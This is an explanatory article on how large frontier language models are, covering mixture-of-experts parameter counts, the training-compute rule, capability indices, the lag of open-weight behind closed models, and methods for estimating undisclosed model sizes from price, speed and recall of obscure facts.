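# How large frontier AI models are, and how far open models trail closed ones

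## Parameters, mixture-of-experts models and open weights

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and predicts how it continues. The model stores what it has learned as a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and developers measure its size by how many there are. Model sizes grew about a thousandfold between 2018 and 2020 and more slowly after that, and most of the leading developers no longer publish them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models on their own servers and sell access, while other companies, including DeepSeek in China, put their models' parameters online for anyone to download. So far the downloadable models have reached each new level of ability some months after the closed ones.

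A model's size largely determines what hardware it needs and what it costs to run. The delay before open models match closed ones determines how long a new capability stays with the company that first built it.

### Dense models and mixtures of experts

A model works in tokens, units of text that are often parts of words. It turns each token into a row of numbers and passes that row through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies the row by tables of parameters. The parameters start as random numbers. During training, the model predicts the next token in existing text, and an algorithm measures the error and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of tokens, the developer stops training and the parameters stay fixed. Running the finished model to produce answers is called inference.

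A dense model uses all of its parameters to process each token. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is dense, so it uses all 405 billion parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits part of each layer into many small blocks, called "experts", and runs only a few of them for any one token. It therefore has two sizes. Its total parameters are all those it stores, and they determine how much memory it needs. Its active parameters are those it uses for a single token, and they determine most of the computation per token.

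DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the design behind these figures. The model has 61 layers, and all but the first three contain 257 experts. One expert processes every token, and a small scoring step chooses eight of the other 256 for each token. This step scores each expert by comparing the token's row of numbers with a reference row for that expert, selects the eight with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs in proportion to those scores.

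Each expert consists of three tables of 7,168 × 2,048 numbers, or about 44 million parameters, according to the layer-by-layer count in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025). With 257 experts in each of 58 layers, the experts hold 656 billion parameters, or 98 per cent of the model. A single token uses nine experts per layer, or 23 billion parameters in all. Every token also uses roughly 14 billion other parameters, mostly in attention (the part of a layer that relates tokens to one another), which brings the total per token to 37 billion.

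The nine experts used for each token together hold 396 million parameters, exactly as many as the undivided block in each of the first three layers. So a layer with experts needs about as much computation per token as an ordinary one, although its experts store almost thirty times as many parameters. The design saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need any of the other experts. All the model's parameters therefore have to stay in memory, which takes about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes per parameter.

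### The compute rule

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations), that go into training a model. The usual estimate goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Applying one parameter to one token takes a multiplication and an addition, so two operations. Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how much each parameter contributed to the error, and this costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

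training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training used about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, also written 3.3e24.

A common mistake is to use the total parameter count in the formula. For DeepSeek-V3 that gives 6.0e25 FLOP, which is eighteen times too high because inactive experts do no arithmetic for a token. Kaplan and colleagues did not need to distinguish total from active parameters because their formula describes dense models.

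The rule has other, smaller inaccuracies. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embedding tables, which convert tokens into numbers, from the parameter count, whereas the later Chinchilla study of the same relationships included them. In DeepSeek-V3 those tables hold 1.9 billion parameters, so the choice changes the result by about 5 per cent at most. The rule also omits the computation needed to relate tokens to one another across a long text. Kaplan and colleagues treat this computation as minor as long as the width of the layers exceeds a twelfth of the text's length in tokens. DeepSeek-V3 has a width of 7,168 and was trained mostly on texts of 4,096 tokens, so it is far above that threshold.

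The rule counts only one phase of one training run. In DeepSeek's case, that phase took 2.66 million of the 2.79 million hours of processor time that the company reports, so the rule misses little of the reported total. Both figures leave out the company's earlier research and trial runs. If a model goes through long further training by trial and error (reinforcement learning) after the main phase, that training needs a separate count.

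### Why size, compute and capability differ

None of these measures is a reliable stand-in for the others. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) puts the training compute of Falcon-180B, a dense model released in September 2023, at 3.8e24 FLOP. That is slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 used, and Falcon-180B also runs almost five times as many parameters per token. Yet DeepSeek-V3, released sixteen months later, is far more capable. It scores 133 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research organisation Epoch AI computes from many tests, while Falcon-180B scores 112. For comparison, 20 points on the index separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model of mid-2024, from OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025.

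Llama 3.1 405B uses eleven times as many parameters per token as DeepSeek-V3 and scores 129. This difference is less certain than the first, because Epoch's 90 per cent intervals for the two models overlap. DeepSeek's own tests also put V3 ahead, by 64.4 to 52.8 on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, and by 61.6 to 49.0 on a set of competition mathematics problems, although Llama scored higher in reading comprehension. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted in August that Qwen 3.8 27B, with 27 billion parameters, came within one point of a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion on another widely used index.

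A model's parameter count indicates how much it can store, and training compute is the amount of computation used to train it. Capability depends on both, and also on the quality of the training text, the training methods, and what the developer does with the model after the main training phase. Developers may also overtrain a small model, which means training it on more text than would minimise training compute, so that it is cheap to run. A model's size therefore can't be inferred from its score, and size is a poor predictor of score unless the models being compared are close in date and method.

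### Grades of openness

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, define a closed model, the least open kind, as a system that receives text through an interface, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. The procedure may involve several models, concealed instructions, filters or a web search, so a closed model's score measures the whole service. The provider can also change any part of the procedure. The paper cites a test of recognising prime numbers on which the results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions.

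An open-weight model, in their definition, comes with all its parameters, the tokenizer that splits text into tokens, a full description of the architecture and enough code to run it. Anyone who downloads the model has a copy that the developer can't change or take back.

Open-weight models also differ in their licences. A permissive licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, while a restrictive one limits who may use it or for what purpose. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, does not count restrictive licences as open source because its definition rules out discrimination against groups of users or fields of use. People who ignore a licence can still run the model, because nothing in the model file enforces the terms.

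The last grade, which is rare, adds the training data and training code, so outsiders can study how the data shaped the model or try to repeat the training. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the Initiative's definition requires. It does point to a national model from a public consortium in Switzerland, which released the weights, data and training code together. Most models called "open source" are therefore misnamed, and Mozilla uses "open" for any model with downloadable weights. That is also the useful sense for tracking how a capability spreads, because developers lose control of a model once others download its weights.

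### Frontier, lag and gap

The frontier is the highest capability that any model has reached by a given date. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level and an open model reaching it. The gap is the difference in score between the best closed model and the best open model on a given date. Suppose a closed model scores 100 on some index on 1 January, another closed model scores 106 on 1 April, and an open model scores 101 on 1 June. The lag at level 100 is five months, and the gap on 1 July is 106 − 101 = 5 points. The lag at level 106 is still unknown on 1 July, but it will be longer than three months.

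The lag in months can shrink even if the gap in points stays the same or widens, because converting points into months depends on how fast the frontier is rising. Epoch AI finds that the frontier of its index rose by 6 points a year among ordinary models and has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024 among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A 5-point gap equals ten months of progress at the first rate and just over four months at the second.

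### What the capability indices measure

Single tests, or benchmarks, wear out. Once the best models get nearly everything right, a benchmark can no longer tell them apart, and the hardest ones cannot separate weak models that all score zero. The ECI gets around this by joining benchmarks together, currently 41 of them by Epoch AI's count. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who give every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty on the same scale and fit both to the known results with

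expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 per cent and the slope differs by benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark should score 50 per cent. Models that never sat the same test become comparable through others that did.

The equation determines only relative positions, since shifting or stretching the whole scale fits the data equally well. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* therefore sets the scale by convention, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Ho and colleagues concede that no single number can capture what a model can do. Claude models, for instance, did better on a programming benchmark than their overall score predicted, and worse on one that involves images. Still, models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, with an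 average rank correlation of 0.73 among fifteen benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. That is high enough to make a single score informative, though it allows for many exceptions.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, uses a simpler method for its Intelligence Index, on which Qwen did so well. Version 5.0.1 is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four equal categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The average can hide large differences between categories. Raschka lists the French model Mistral Large 4 at 26.0 overall, with 40.6 in knowledge work and 13.0 in science. The company also changes the index's components often, so a score is of little use without its version number. Version 4.3, of September 2026, gave 30 per cent of the weight to a category for agents, which version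 5.0.1 no longer has. The company's separate capability indices each cover one profession or field, such as law or finance, and weight skills by how often real work in that field requires them, according to Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology*.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model by its 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task, as timed on skilled people, that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, METR runs each model several times on every task and fits a curve of success against the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is where the curve crosses 50 per cent. OpenAI's o3, a leading model of spring 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself worked. It also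 reflects a narrow range of work, since all the tasks in the original measurement involved software engineering or research, a limitation that METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges. Within that range, it agrees fairly well with the broader index. Ho and colleagues' capability scores accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

With these quantities, a forecaster asks two questions. How large are the leading models, given that most of their developers don't disclose the size? And once one of those models can do something new, how soon will another developer's model be able to do it too?

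## How to build the record of disclosed model sizes

Estimates of undisclosed model sizes have to start from the disclosed ones. The record of disclosed sizes is a table with one row per model, listing its release date, its total and active parameter counts, and the source of those counts. Most of the counts are in the developers' technical reports. Deciding which models to include and whether to plot total or active parameters is harder than finding the counts, because these choices can turn a rising trend into a falling one.

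### Choosing the models

*Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) lists the sizes of 238 notable machine-learning models from the 1950s to 2022. A model qualified if it had more than 1,000 citations, had widely accepted historical importance, set a record on a relevant benchmark, or ran in an important product such as a widely used search engine. Only the largest model from each paper was included. These rules suit a history of the whole field but are too loose for a series of leading language models, because a small model can earn 1,000 citations for a clever method.

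A narrower rule is to include a language model only if it was among the most capable models, or the most capable open models, when it was released. Capability is a better test than size. Google's Switch, an early mixture-of-experts model from January 2021, had about 1.6 trillion parameters, more than almost any open model of 2025, but it was a research demonstration. Also, a series that includes only models that set a new size record can never fall.

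Each base model should appear once, because developers often train an existing model further and release it under a new name with the same number of parameters. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives the same total and active parameter counts for DeepSeek V3 and for R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on it. Entering R1 as a second data point would make growth look slower than it was.

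### Checking a published count

Anyone can check an open model's stated parameter count against the size of its files. Amazon's Ergo, from December 2026, has a stated total of 1.1 trillion parameters. According to eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo*, the version that stores each parameter in two bytes takes up 2.22 terabytes, which makes 1.11 trillion parameters. Compressed versions are less reliable for this check because four-bit formats also store scaling factors for groups of parameters, and developers usually keep some tables at higher precision. Ergo's four-bit file is 626 gigabytes, which at half a byte per parameter would mean 1.25 trillion parameters, 13 per cent too many.

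The other check is to calculate the parameter counts from the architecture. Kimi K3, by the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, has a stated total of 2.8 trillion parameters. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers, of which one is dense and the other 92 have 896 experts each. If each expert consists of three tables, as in DeepSeek-V3, the listed dimensions give 3 × 3,584 × 3,072, or 33 million parameters per expert. The experts together then hold 2.72 trillion, which leaves roughly 80 billion for everything else. A token uses sixteen experts per layer, or 49 billion parameters, so about 55 billion of the stated 104 billion active parameters must come from outside the experts. That fits within the 80 billion, so both published counts are plausible.

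### Dating a release

A model can have several release dates. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Epoch AI keeps separate columns for a model's first publication and for the release of the version tested. Kimi K3 was available as a service on 16 July 2026, and Moonshot AI promised that day, in *Kimi K3* (2026), to release the weights by 27 July. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* dates the release of the weights to 27 July, while *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) dates it to 26 July. Time zones could explain the difference.

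The most useful date for a size series is the first day outsiders could use the model, since closed and open models both have one. The date the weights were released belongs in a second column. A difference of eleven days hardly affects a growth rate measured over two years, but it matters when measuring a lag of only a few months.

Sometimes a model's release date has to be estimated. The report on DeepSeek's V4-Pro dates from June 2026, but the model may be older. The report compares V4-Pro with Kimi K2.6, which came out on 20 April, so the comparison was made no earlier than that. Moonshot claims its models were the largest open ones for nine of the twelve months before K3. If those nine months began with Kimi K2 in July 2025, a larger open model appeared around April 2026. V4-Pro may be that model, so "April to June 2026" is a reasonable entry for its release date.

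### Marking undisclosed sizes

A leading model with no published size should stay in the table with its size cell left empty. Leaving the model out would hide that almost all disclosed sizes after 2023 are for open models. Copying its predecessor's size would suggest, without evidence, that sizes had stopped growing.

The record can grade uncertain entries as Epoch AI's model table does, with labels such as Confident, Likely, Speculative and Unknown. In that table, GPT-5 has a figure for training compute and is labeled Speculative, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro has no figure and is labeled Unknown. Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max, which Epoch describes as a model on the scale of one trillion parameters, is also labeled Speculative. With these labels, anyone fitting a trend can do so both with and without the doubtful entries.

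### The series from GPT-1 to December 2026

The sizes of OpenAI's models in the table come from Erdil's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (2024). OpenAI has not confirmed the reported size of GPT-4. Kimi K2's sizes come from the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), V4-Pro's from DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and Ergo's from ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026).

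| Model | First available | Total parameters | Active parameters | Status of the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | mid-2018 | 117 million | 117 million | published |
| GPT-3 | mid-2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion | published |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.8 trillion | unconfirmed | reported |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | published |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | published |
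| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | published |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April to June 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | published |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | published |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | published |

As of early December 2026, Kimi K3 still appears to be the largest open model. Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* reports that before K3, V4-Pro shared first place with LongCat-2.0, a model of the same size from the Chinese company Meituan. It also mentions a planned 2.7-trillion-parameter model from MiniMax, another Chinese developer. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) describes Alibaba's 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 as due for open release, but neither it nor the MiniMax model would be larger than K3.

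Later releases have not exceeded Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters either. Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4, which has 1 trillion parameters, in late October, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Kimi K3.1 Pro followed a week later and also has 2.8 trillion, but Moonshot made it by training K3 further, according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, so it does not get its own row.

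### Working out a growth rate

For two models, the yearly growth factor is

growth per year = (later size ÷ earlier size)^(1 ÷ years between them)

GPT-3 came two years after GPT-1 and was 1,496 times as large, so size grew about 39-fold a year (the square root of 1,496 is 38.7). GPT-4 came two years and nine months after GPT-3 and was reportedly 10.3 times as large, so size grew about 2.3-fold a year.

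The second rate depends on GPT-4's reported size, which is unconfirmed, but the slowdown would be clear even if that figure were off by a factor of two. At the earlier pace, GPT-4 would have had about 4 quadrillion parameters, more than two thousand times the reported figure.

With more than two models, the usual method is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of size:

log₁₀(size) = a + b × year

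The slope b is the number of factors of ten by which size grows each year, so size is multiplied by 10^b each year and doubles every 12 × 0.301 ÷ b months. The logarithm is necessary because Kimi K3 is about 24,000 times as large as GPT-1, and a line fitted to the raw sizes would depend almost entirely on the last few models.

A line fitted to the total parameters of the five open models from Llama 3.1 405B to Kimi K3, with V4-Pro dated to June 2026, has a slope of 0.36, which means total parameters grew 2.3-fold a year, doubling every ten months. Dating V4-Pro to April instead raises the growth rate to 2.4-fold a year. Using only the first and last models raises it to 2.6-fold, because K3 is larger than the fitted line predicts for its date.

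Each of these five models is larger than the one before. Adding Mistral Large 4 and Ergo, which came later and are smaller, cuts the growth rate to 1.6-fold a year. The higher rate describes the largest open models, so it is the one to use when forecasting the hardware that the biggest open model will need. The lower rate describes prominent open releases in general.

### Total and active parameters give opposite trends

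Between July 2024 and July 2026, the leading open model's total parameter count rose about sevenfold, from 405 billion to 2.8 trillion, while its active parameter count fell 74 per cent, from 405 billion to 104 billion. Models therefore appear to grow 2.6-fold a year if the record plots total parameters, but to halve in size every year if it plots active parameters.

The halving is misleading because the whole fall came from a single change in design. The active parameter count dropped from 405 billion in Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, to 37 billion in DeepSeek-V3, a mixture of experts released five months later, and has nearly tripled since.

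A fitted line shows the same problem. When the line is fitted to all five models, the active count falls by about 35 per cent a year, but the line accounts for only 13 per cent of the variation. Without Llama, the active count rises 1.7-fold a year. Removing Llama barely changes the growth in total parameters, from 2.3-fold to 2.1-fold a year. When a single model determines whether a trend rises or falls, the series should be split at that model.

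Total parameters are the right count to plot for questions about memory, and active parameters for questions about computation per token. Neither count measures the total computation used in training. V4-Pro has 1.6 times as many total parameters as Kimi K2, but DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, compared with 15.5 trillion for K2, and it uses 1.5 times as many parameters per token. By the compute rule, its main training phase took more than three times as much computation as K2's.

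### The parameter gap of 2022

Villalobos and colleagues fitted the same kind of line to their 238 models. Before 2018, model size grew by 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, or about 26 per cent. From 2018 to 2022, a single line gives growth of 0.9 orders of magnitude a year, or almost eightfold, with size doubling about every four months. But that line accounts for only 31 per cent of the variation, and the researchers thought two separate trends might describe the data better.

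Since 2020, researchers had published many language models with fewer than 20 billion parameters and many with more than 70 billion, but very few in between. The study calls this scarcity the parameter gap. Model size grew about threefold a year below the gap but showed no trend among the 27 models above it. The paper gives the slope for those 27 models as 0 orders of magnitude a year, and the study's summary on Epoch's website, *Machine learning model sizes and the parameter gap* (2022), gives −0.1. The interval runs from −0.4 to 0.2, so the two figures are equally compatible with the data.

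To test whether chance could have produced the gap, the researchers assumed a single exponential trend with random scatter. They simulated 238 models on the real dates, noted the widest gap between two groups of at least ten models, and repeated this 10,000 times. For the whole dataset, they estimated the probability of so wide a gap at about 1 in 100,000, which is too small to count directly in 10,000 runs. For language models alone, where the gap mainly lies, the probability was 1 in 50. This is still low, but it is evidence only against a single smooth trend and doesn't show what caused the gap.

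Villalobos and colleagues favoured two explanations for the gap in model sizes above 20 billion parameters. The first is that a single server could train a model of up to about that size, and going beyond it required engineering work that was worthwhile only for a much larger model. The second, which they considered better supported, is that GPT-3 was ten times as large as any earlier language model, so anyone who wanted to beat it built something of similar size, while everyone else worked on cheaper models for narrower purposes.

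They expected the gap to close within a couple of years, and it has. Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, both from 2026, fall inside it. They also found no growth in the largest models, those above the gap, and expected the overall trend to slow as a result, which fits the lower growth rates since.

Mixtures of experts can also distort trends in model size. In the study, Switch and GShard, two very large early mixtures of experts from Google, made the language models above the gap appear to shrink over time, although the trend was flat without them.

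### Omdia's estimate of 5 per cent a year

*Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up*, published by the research firm Omdia in May 2026, reports that frontier models have grown in size by about 5 per cent a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021. The 5 per cent figure is far lower than any growth rate in the table above would suggest. The announcement doesn't name the models or give their starting size, so we can only infer why the figure is so low.

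Growth of 5 per cent a year compounds to 28 per cent over five years, so if Omdia's series ends at 1.6 trillion parameters, the size of V4-Pro, it must begin at about 1.25 trillion. In 2021 only mixtures of experts were that large. Apart from a trillion-parameter Nvidia model used to demonstrate training on thousands of processors, the largest dense model in Villalobos and colleagues' list for that year is Microsoft's Turing-NLG, with 530 billion. Omdia's series therefore probably starts with a mixture of experts like Switch, unless it includes estimates for closed models.

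The yearly growth rate depends heavily on the starting point, as the table shows for three possible choices. The second column is based on V4-Pro being available in May 2026.

| Starting point | Growth per year to V4-Pro (1.6 trillion) | Growth per year to Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| Switch, 1.6 trillion, January 2021 | 0% | 11% |
| Turing-NLG, 530 billion, October 2021 | 27% | 42% |
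| GPT-3, 175 billion, still the largest dense model in January 2021 | 51% | 66% |

Omdia's figure of 5 per cent lies between the two results for Switch. The rates also depend on the end date. Including Kimi K3, which came out two months after the announcement, raises every rate in the table by at least 11 percentage points.

Starting with an early mixture of experts also sets a very high value for 2021, which makes growth before that year look faster and growth after it look slower. Part of the contrast Omdia draws between the two periods may therefore come from one or two unusual models. Switch is also a poor baseline for leading models because it was never one of them.

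A single rate for the whole period also hides changes in growth within it. Erdil estimates that the leading closed models of late 2024 had only 200 to 400 billion parameters, well below GPT-4's reported size. If he is right, leading models grew until 2023, then shrank, and have grown again since, and an average from 2021 to 2026 describes none of these phases. The main point of Omdia's announcement still holds, because even the highest rate in the table, 66 per cent a year, is far below the 39-fold yearly growth from GPT-1 to GPT-3.

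## How to estimate the size of a model whose developer does not disclose it

Outsiders have to infer a closed model's size from what customers can observe, namely its price, speed and output text. Price and speed indicate how much computation each token takes. The text shows how much the model has memorised, which depends on how many parameters it has. Published estimates for a single model can differ more than sixfold, so an estimate is of little use unless its method is given.

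### Price and output speed

To produce each token, a server reads the parameters that the token uses from memory and does arithmetic with them, so a bigger model is slower or needs more processors. The operator can make each token cheaper by handling many users' requests together, because the server then reads the parameters once for all of them, but each user waits longer for the next token. Each model size therefore has its own curve of possible speeds and costs, and a model's actual price and speed rule out the sizes whose curves don't reach that point.

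Erdil applied this reasoning to GPT-4o in December 2024. At the time, OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for it and delivered 100 to 150 tokens a second to each user. GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier model, cost $30 and reached at most about 55 tokens a second, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. These figures alone suggest that GPT-4o was much smaller than GPT-4.

Erdil used a cost model built at Epoch AI, which gives speed and cost curves for GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it on Nvidia's H200 processors, at $3 per processor-hour. OpenAI had to comfortably exceed 100 tokens a second and presumably earn a margin, which it could do with a model about an eighth of GPT-4's size. An eighth of GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion parameters is 225 billion, which Erdil gives as about 200 billion. The estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, so the range is 100 to 400 billion.

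The largest unknown in this calculation is the profit margin. A processor that costs $3 an hour and earns $10 per million tokens has to produce 300,000 tokens an hour, or 83 a second across all its users, to break even. If OpenAI kept half the price as margin, the same processor would have to produce 167 a second, which would require a smaller model or a more efficient server.

The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet depends even more on the assumed profit margin. Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens and delivered about 60 tokens a second. Erdil estimated that a highly optimised server might have run the original GPT-4 at that speed and price without a loss. Sonnet's speed and price are therefore consistent with a model as large as GPT-4, and the estimate is lower because Erdil assumed that Anthropic charges well above cost. Erdil also took into account that Sonnet slowed down little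 even with 100,000 tokens of context, and guessed that it has around 400 billion parameters.

Both figures are for total parameters, although speed and cost depend heavily on active parameters. Erdil estimated the totals by scaling down GPT-4, which assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the newer models have the same proportion of active parameters. Among recent open mixture-of-experts models with published sizes, total parameters range from 18 times the active count in DeepSeek-V3 to 33 times in V4-Pro. If price and speed implied 50 billion active parameters, the total could be from 900 billion to 1.6 trillion, even if the active count were exact.

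The estimate is also uncertain because the developer may use newer processors than those in the cost model, store the parameters in fewer bits, or group requests differently. Each of these changes the speed without changing the parameter count. A large open model is now a better starting point than GPT-4, because its size is public and competition among the several companies serving it pushes its price towards cost.

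### Recall of obscure facts

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size from the facts it has stored. A model must have stored the year in which a small museum opened, because it can't work out the year as it could the answer to a sum. Specifying one year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits, and earlier experiments suggest that a language model stores 2 to 4 bits of factual information per parameter. A model that stores more such facts therefore needs more parameters.

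The first version of the paper, from April 2026, used 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. In the easiest tier, for example, models had to name the capital of Norway, and in the hardest, the country that contains a mountain called Tadekho Hill (Canada). GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions, but about 82 per cent of all the questions it proposed were easy, whatever difficulty Li requested. Most of the harder questions come from the public database Wikidata or ask about the work of individual computer scientists.

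Li used six reference models to sort the questions into seven tiers. The weakest is a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the strongest include Kimi K2.5, with about a trillion, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size is unknown. Each question went into the tier of the weakest model that could answer it, and questions that none could answer went into the seventh tier. Li dropped questions that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong, because these are often ambiguous.

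Another language model then marked the answers. In the April version, a correct answer scored 1, a refusal such as "I don't know" scored 0, and a wrong answer scored −1. An answer about a researcher scored 0.5 if it named the right field but no actual paper, system or colleague. Accuracy, A, is the mean of the seven tiers' average scores.

Li ran the test on 89 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters and fitted a straight line:

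A = 0.147 × log₁₀(N) + 0.132

where N is the number of total parameters in billions. Ten times as many parameters therefore add about 15 percentage points. To estimate the size of a closed model, the equation is solved for N:

N = 10^((A − 0.132) ÷ 0.147)

GPT-5.5 scored 71.9 per cent. The exponent is (0.719 − 0.132) ÷ 0.147 = 3.99, which gives about 9.8 trillion parameters with these rounded coefficients. The paper's figure is 9.7 trillion, with a 90 per cent interval from 3.2 to 28.7 trillion.

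Because accuracy is in the exponent, small differences in it change the estimate substantially. Each additional percentage point multiplies the estimate by 10^(0.01 ÷ 0.147) = 1.17 and corresponds to fourteen questions that the model answers correctly instead of declining. For GPT-5.5, one point adds about 1.6 trillion parameters to the estimate, as many as V4-Pro has in total. An error of seven points multiplies or divides the estimate by three.

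To test the line, Li left out each open model in turn, refitted the line to the others and predicted the missing model's size. Half the predictions were within a factor of 1.59 of the actual size, and 88 per cent were within a factor of three. The worst predictions were about 490 billion parameters for Nvidia's Nemotron-70B, seven times its actual size, and 18 billion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion.

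This test covers only sizes within the range of the open models. Very few of them had a trillion parameters or more, and an estimate of 9.7 trillion extends the line to six times the largest known size. There is some evidence that GPT-5.5 contains more knowledge than any open model in the sample. It scored 38.5 per cent on the sixth tier, compared with 1 per cent for V4-Pro. The difference could come from size, but it could also come from training data that covers obscure subjects better. The method assumes that developers train on broadly similar text, which outsiders cannot check for a closed model.

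### How scoring changes the estimate

Two outside researchers reran Li's code soon after the paper appeared and found that it did not match the paper. The paper stated that a tier's score could fall below zero if a model gave many wrong answers, but the code raised all negative scores to zero.

This floor makes the size estimates for the largest models much higher by inflating the scores of small models. Small models guess at hard questions and get them wrong, so without the floor their scores on the hard tiers would be negative. Raising those scores flattens the calibration line, so each extra point of accuracy corresponds to a larger increase in estimated size.

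The researchers also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including 86 about computer scientists who shared a name with another researcher. Removing the floor and the flagged questions lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.46 trillion, with a 90 per cent interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. They presented this as evidence that the result depends on choices the data can't settle, not as a better estimate of the model's size.

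Open models of known size support that reading. The original method estimated Kimi K2.5 at 3.1 trillion parameters, three times its true size, while the corrected method estimated 680 billion, about a third too low. For DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, the two estimates were similar, at 589 billion with the original method and 564 billion with the corrected one. The correction therefore matters most for the largest models, and the closed models are in that range.

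The paper's author accepted the criticism and listed the results for twelve combinations of penalty, floor and calibration set. The estimates for GPT-5.5 ran from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. The author conceded that a range would have been more honest than a single number, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

The revised paper, from July, removes the penalty for wrong answers. No score can then be negative, so the floor makes no difference. Li also cleaned up the questions and calibrated on 93 open models, which gives

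N = 10^((A − 0.242) ÷ 0.159)

GPT-5.5 answers 82.6 per cent of the questions correctly under the new scoring, which gives an estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters. The 90 per cent interval runs from 1.5 to 15 trillion, a factor of 3.2 in either direction. GPT-5.5 may well be a mixture-of-experts model, and calibrating only on such models raises the estimate to 5.5 trillion.

Li chose the original penalty partly because it fit the open models best, but scoring rules that fit them almost equally well give different estimates for the closed models. In the revised paper, a full penalty with a floor explains 93.4 per cent of the variation among the open models and estimates GPT-5.5 at 4.9 trillion parameters, while a quarter penalty without a floor explains 93.1 per cent and estimates it at 3.0 trillion. Fit to the open models is not enough to choose between these rules, because they differ mainly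 in what they predict beyond the range of known sizes.

Removing the penalty also has a drawback, since a model that declines to answer now scores the same as one that lacks the knowledge. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 72.6 per cent and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scores 51.1 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declines 15 per cent of the fifth-tier questions, while Sonnet 4 declines 85 per cent. The revised formula therefore gives an estimate of 1.1 trillion parameters for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and only 49 billion for Sonnet 4. The difference much more probably comes from training Sonnet 4 to be more cautious, since Anthropic is very unlikely to have shrunk the model more than twentyfold between versions.

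A penalty for wrong answers favours cautious models. Without a penalty, the revised paper puts OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which almost never declines to answer, at 2.2 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.7 at 538 billion. With a penalty of two points per wrong answer, and a floor, their order reverses: GPT-4.1 falls to 1.3 trillion and Opus 4.7 rises to 1.5 trillion. It's worth checking how often a model declines to answer before using an estimate from knowledge probes, and treating the no-penalty figure for a cautious model as a minimum.

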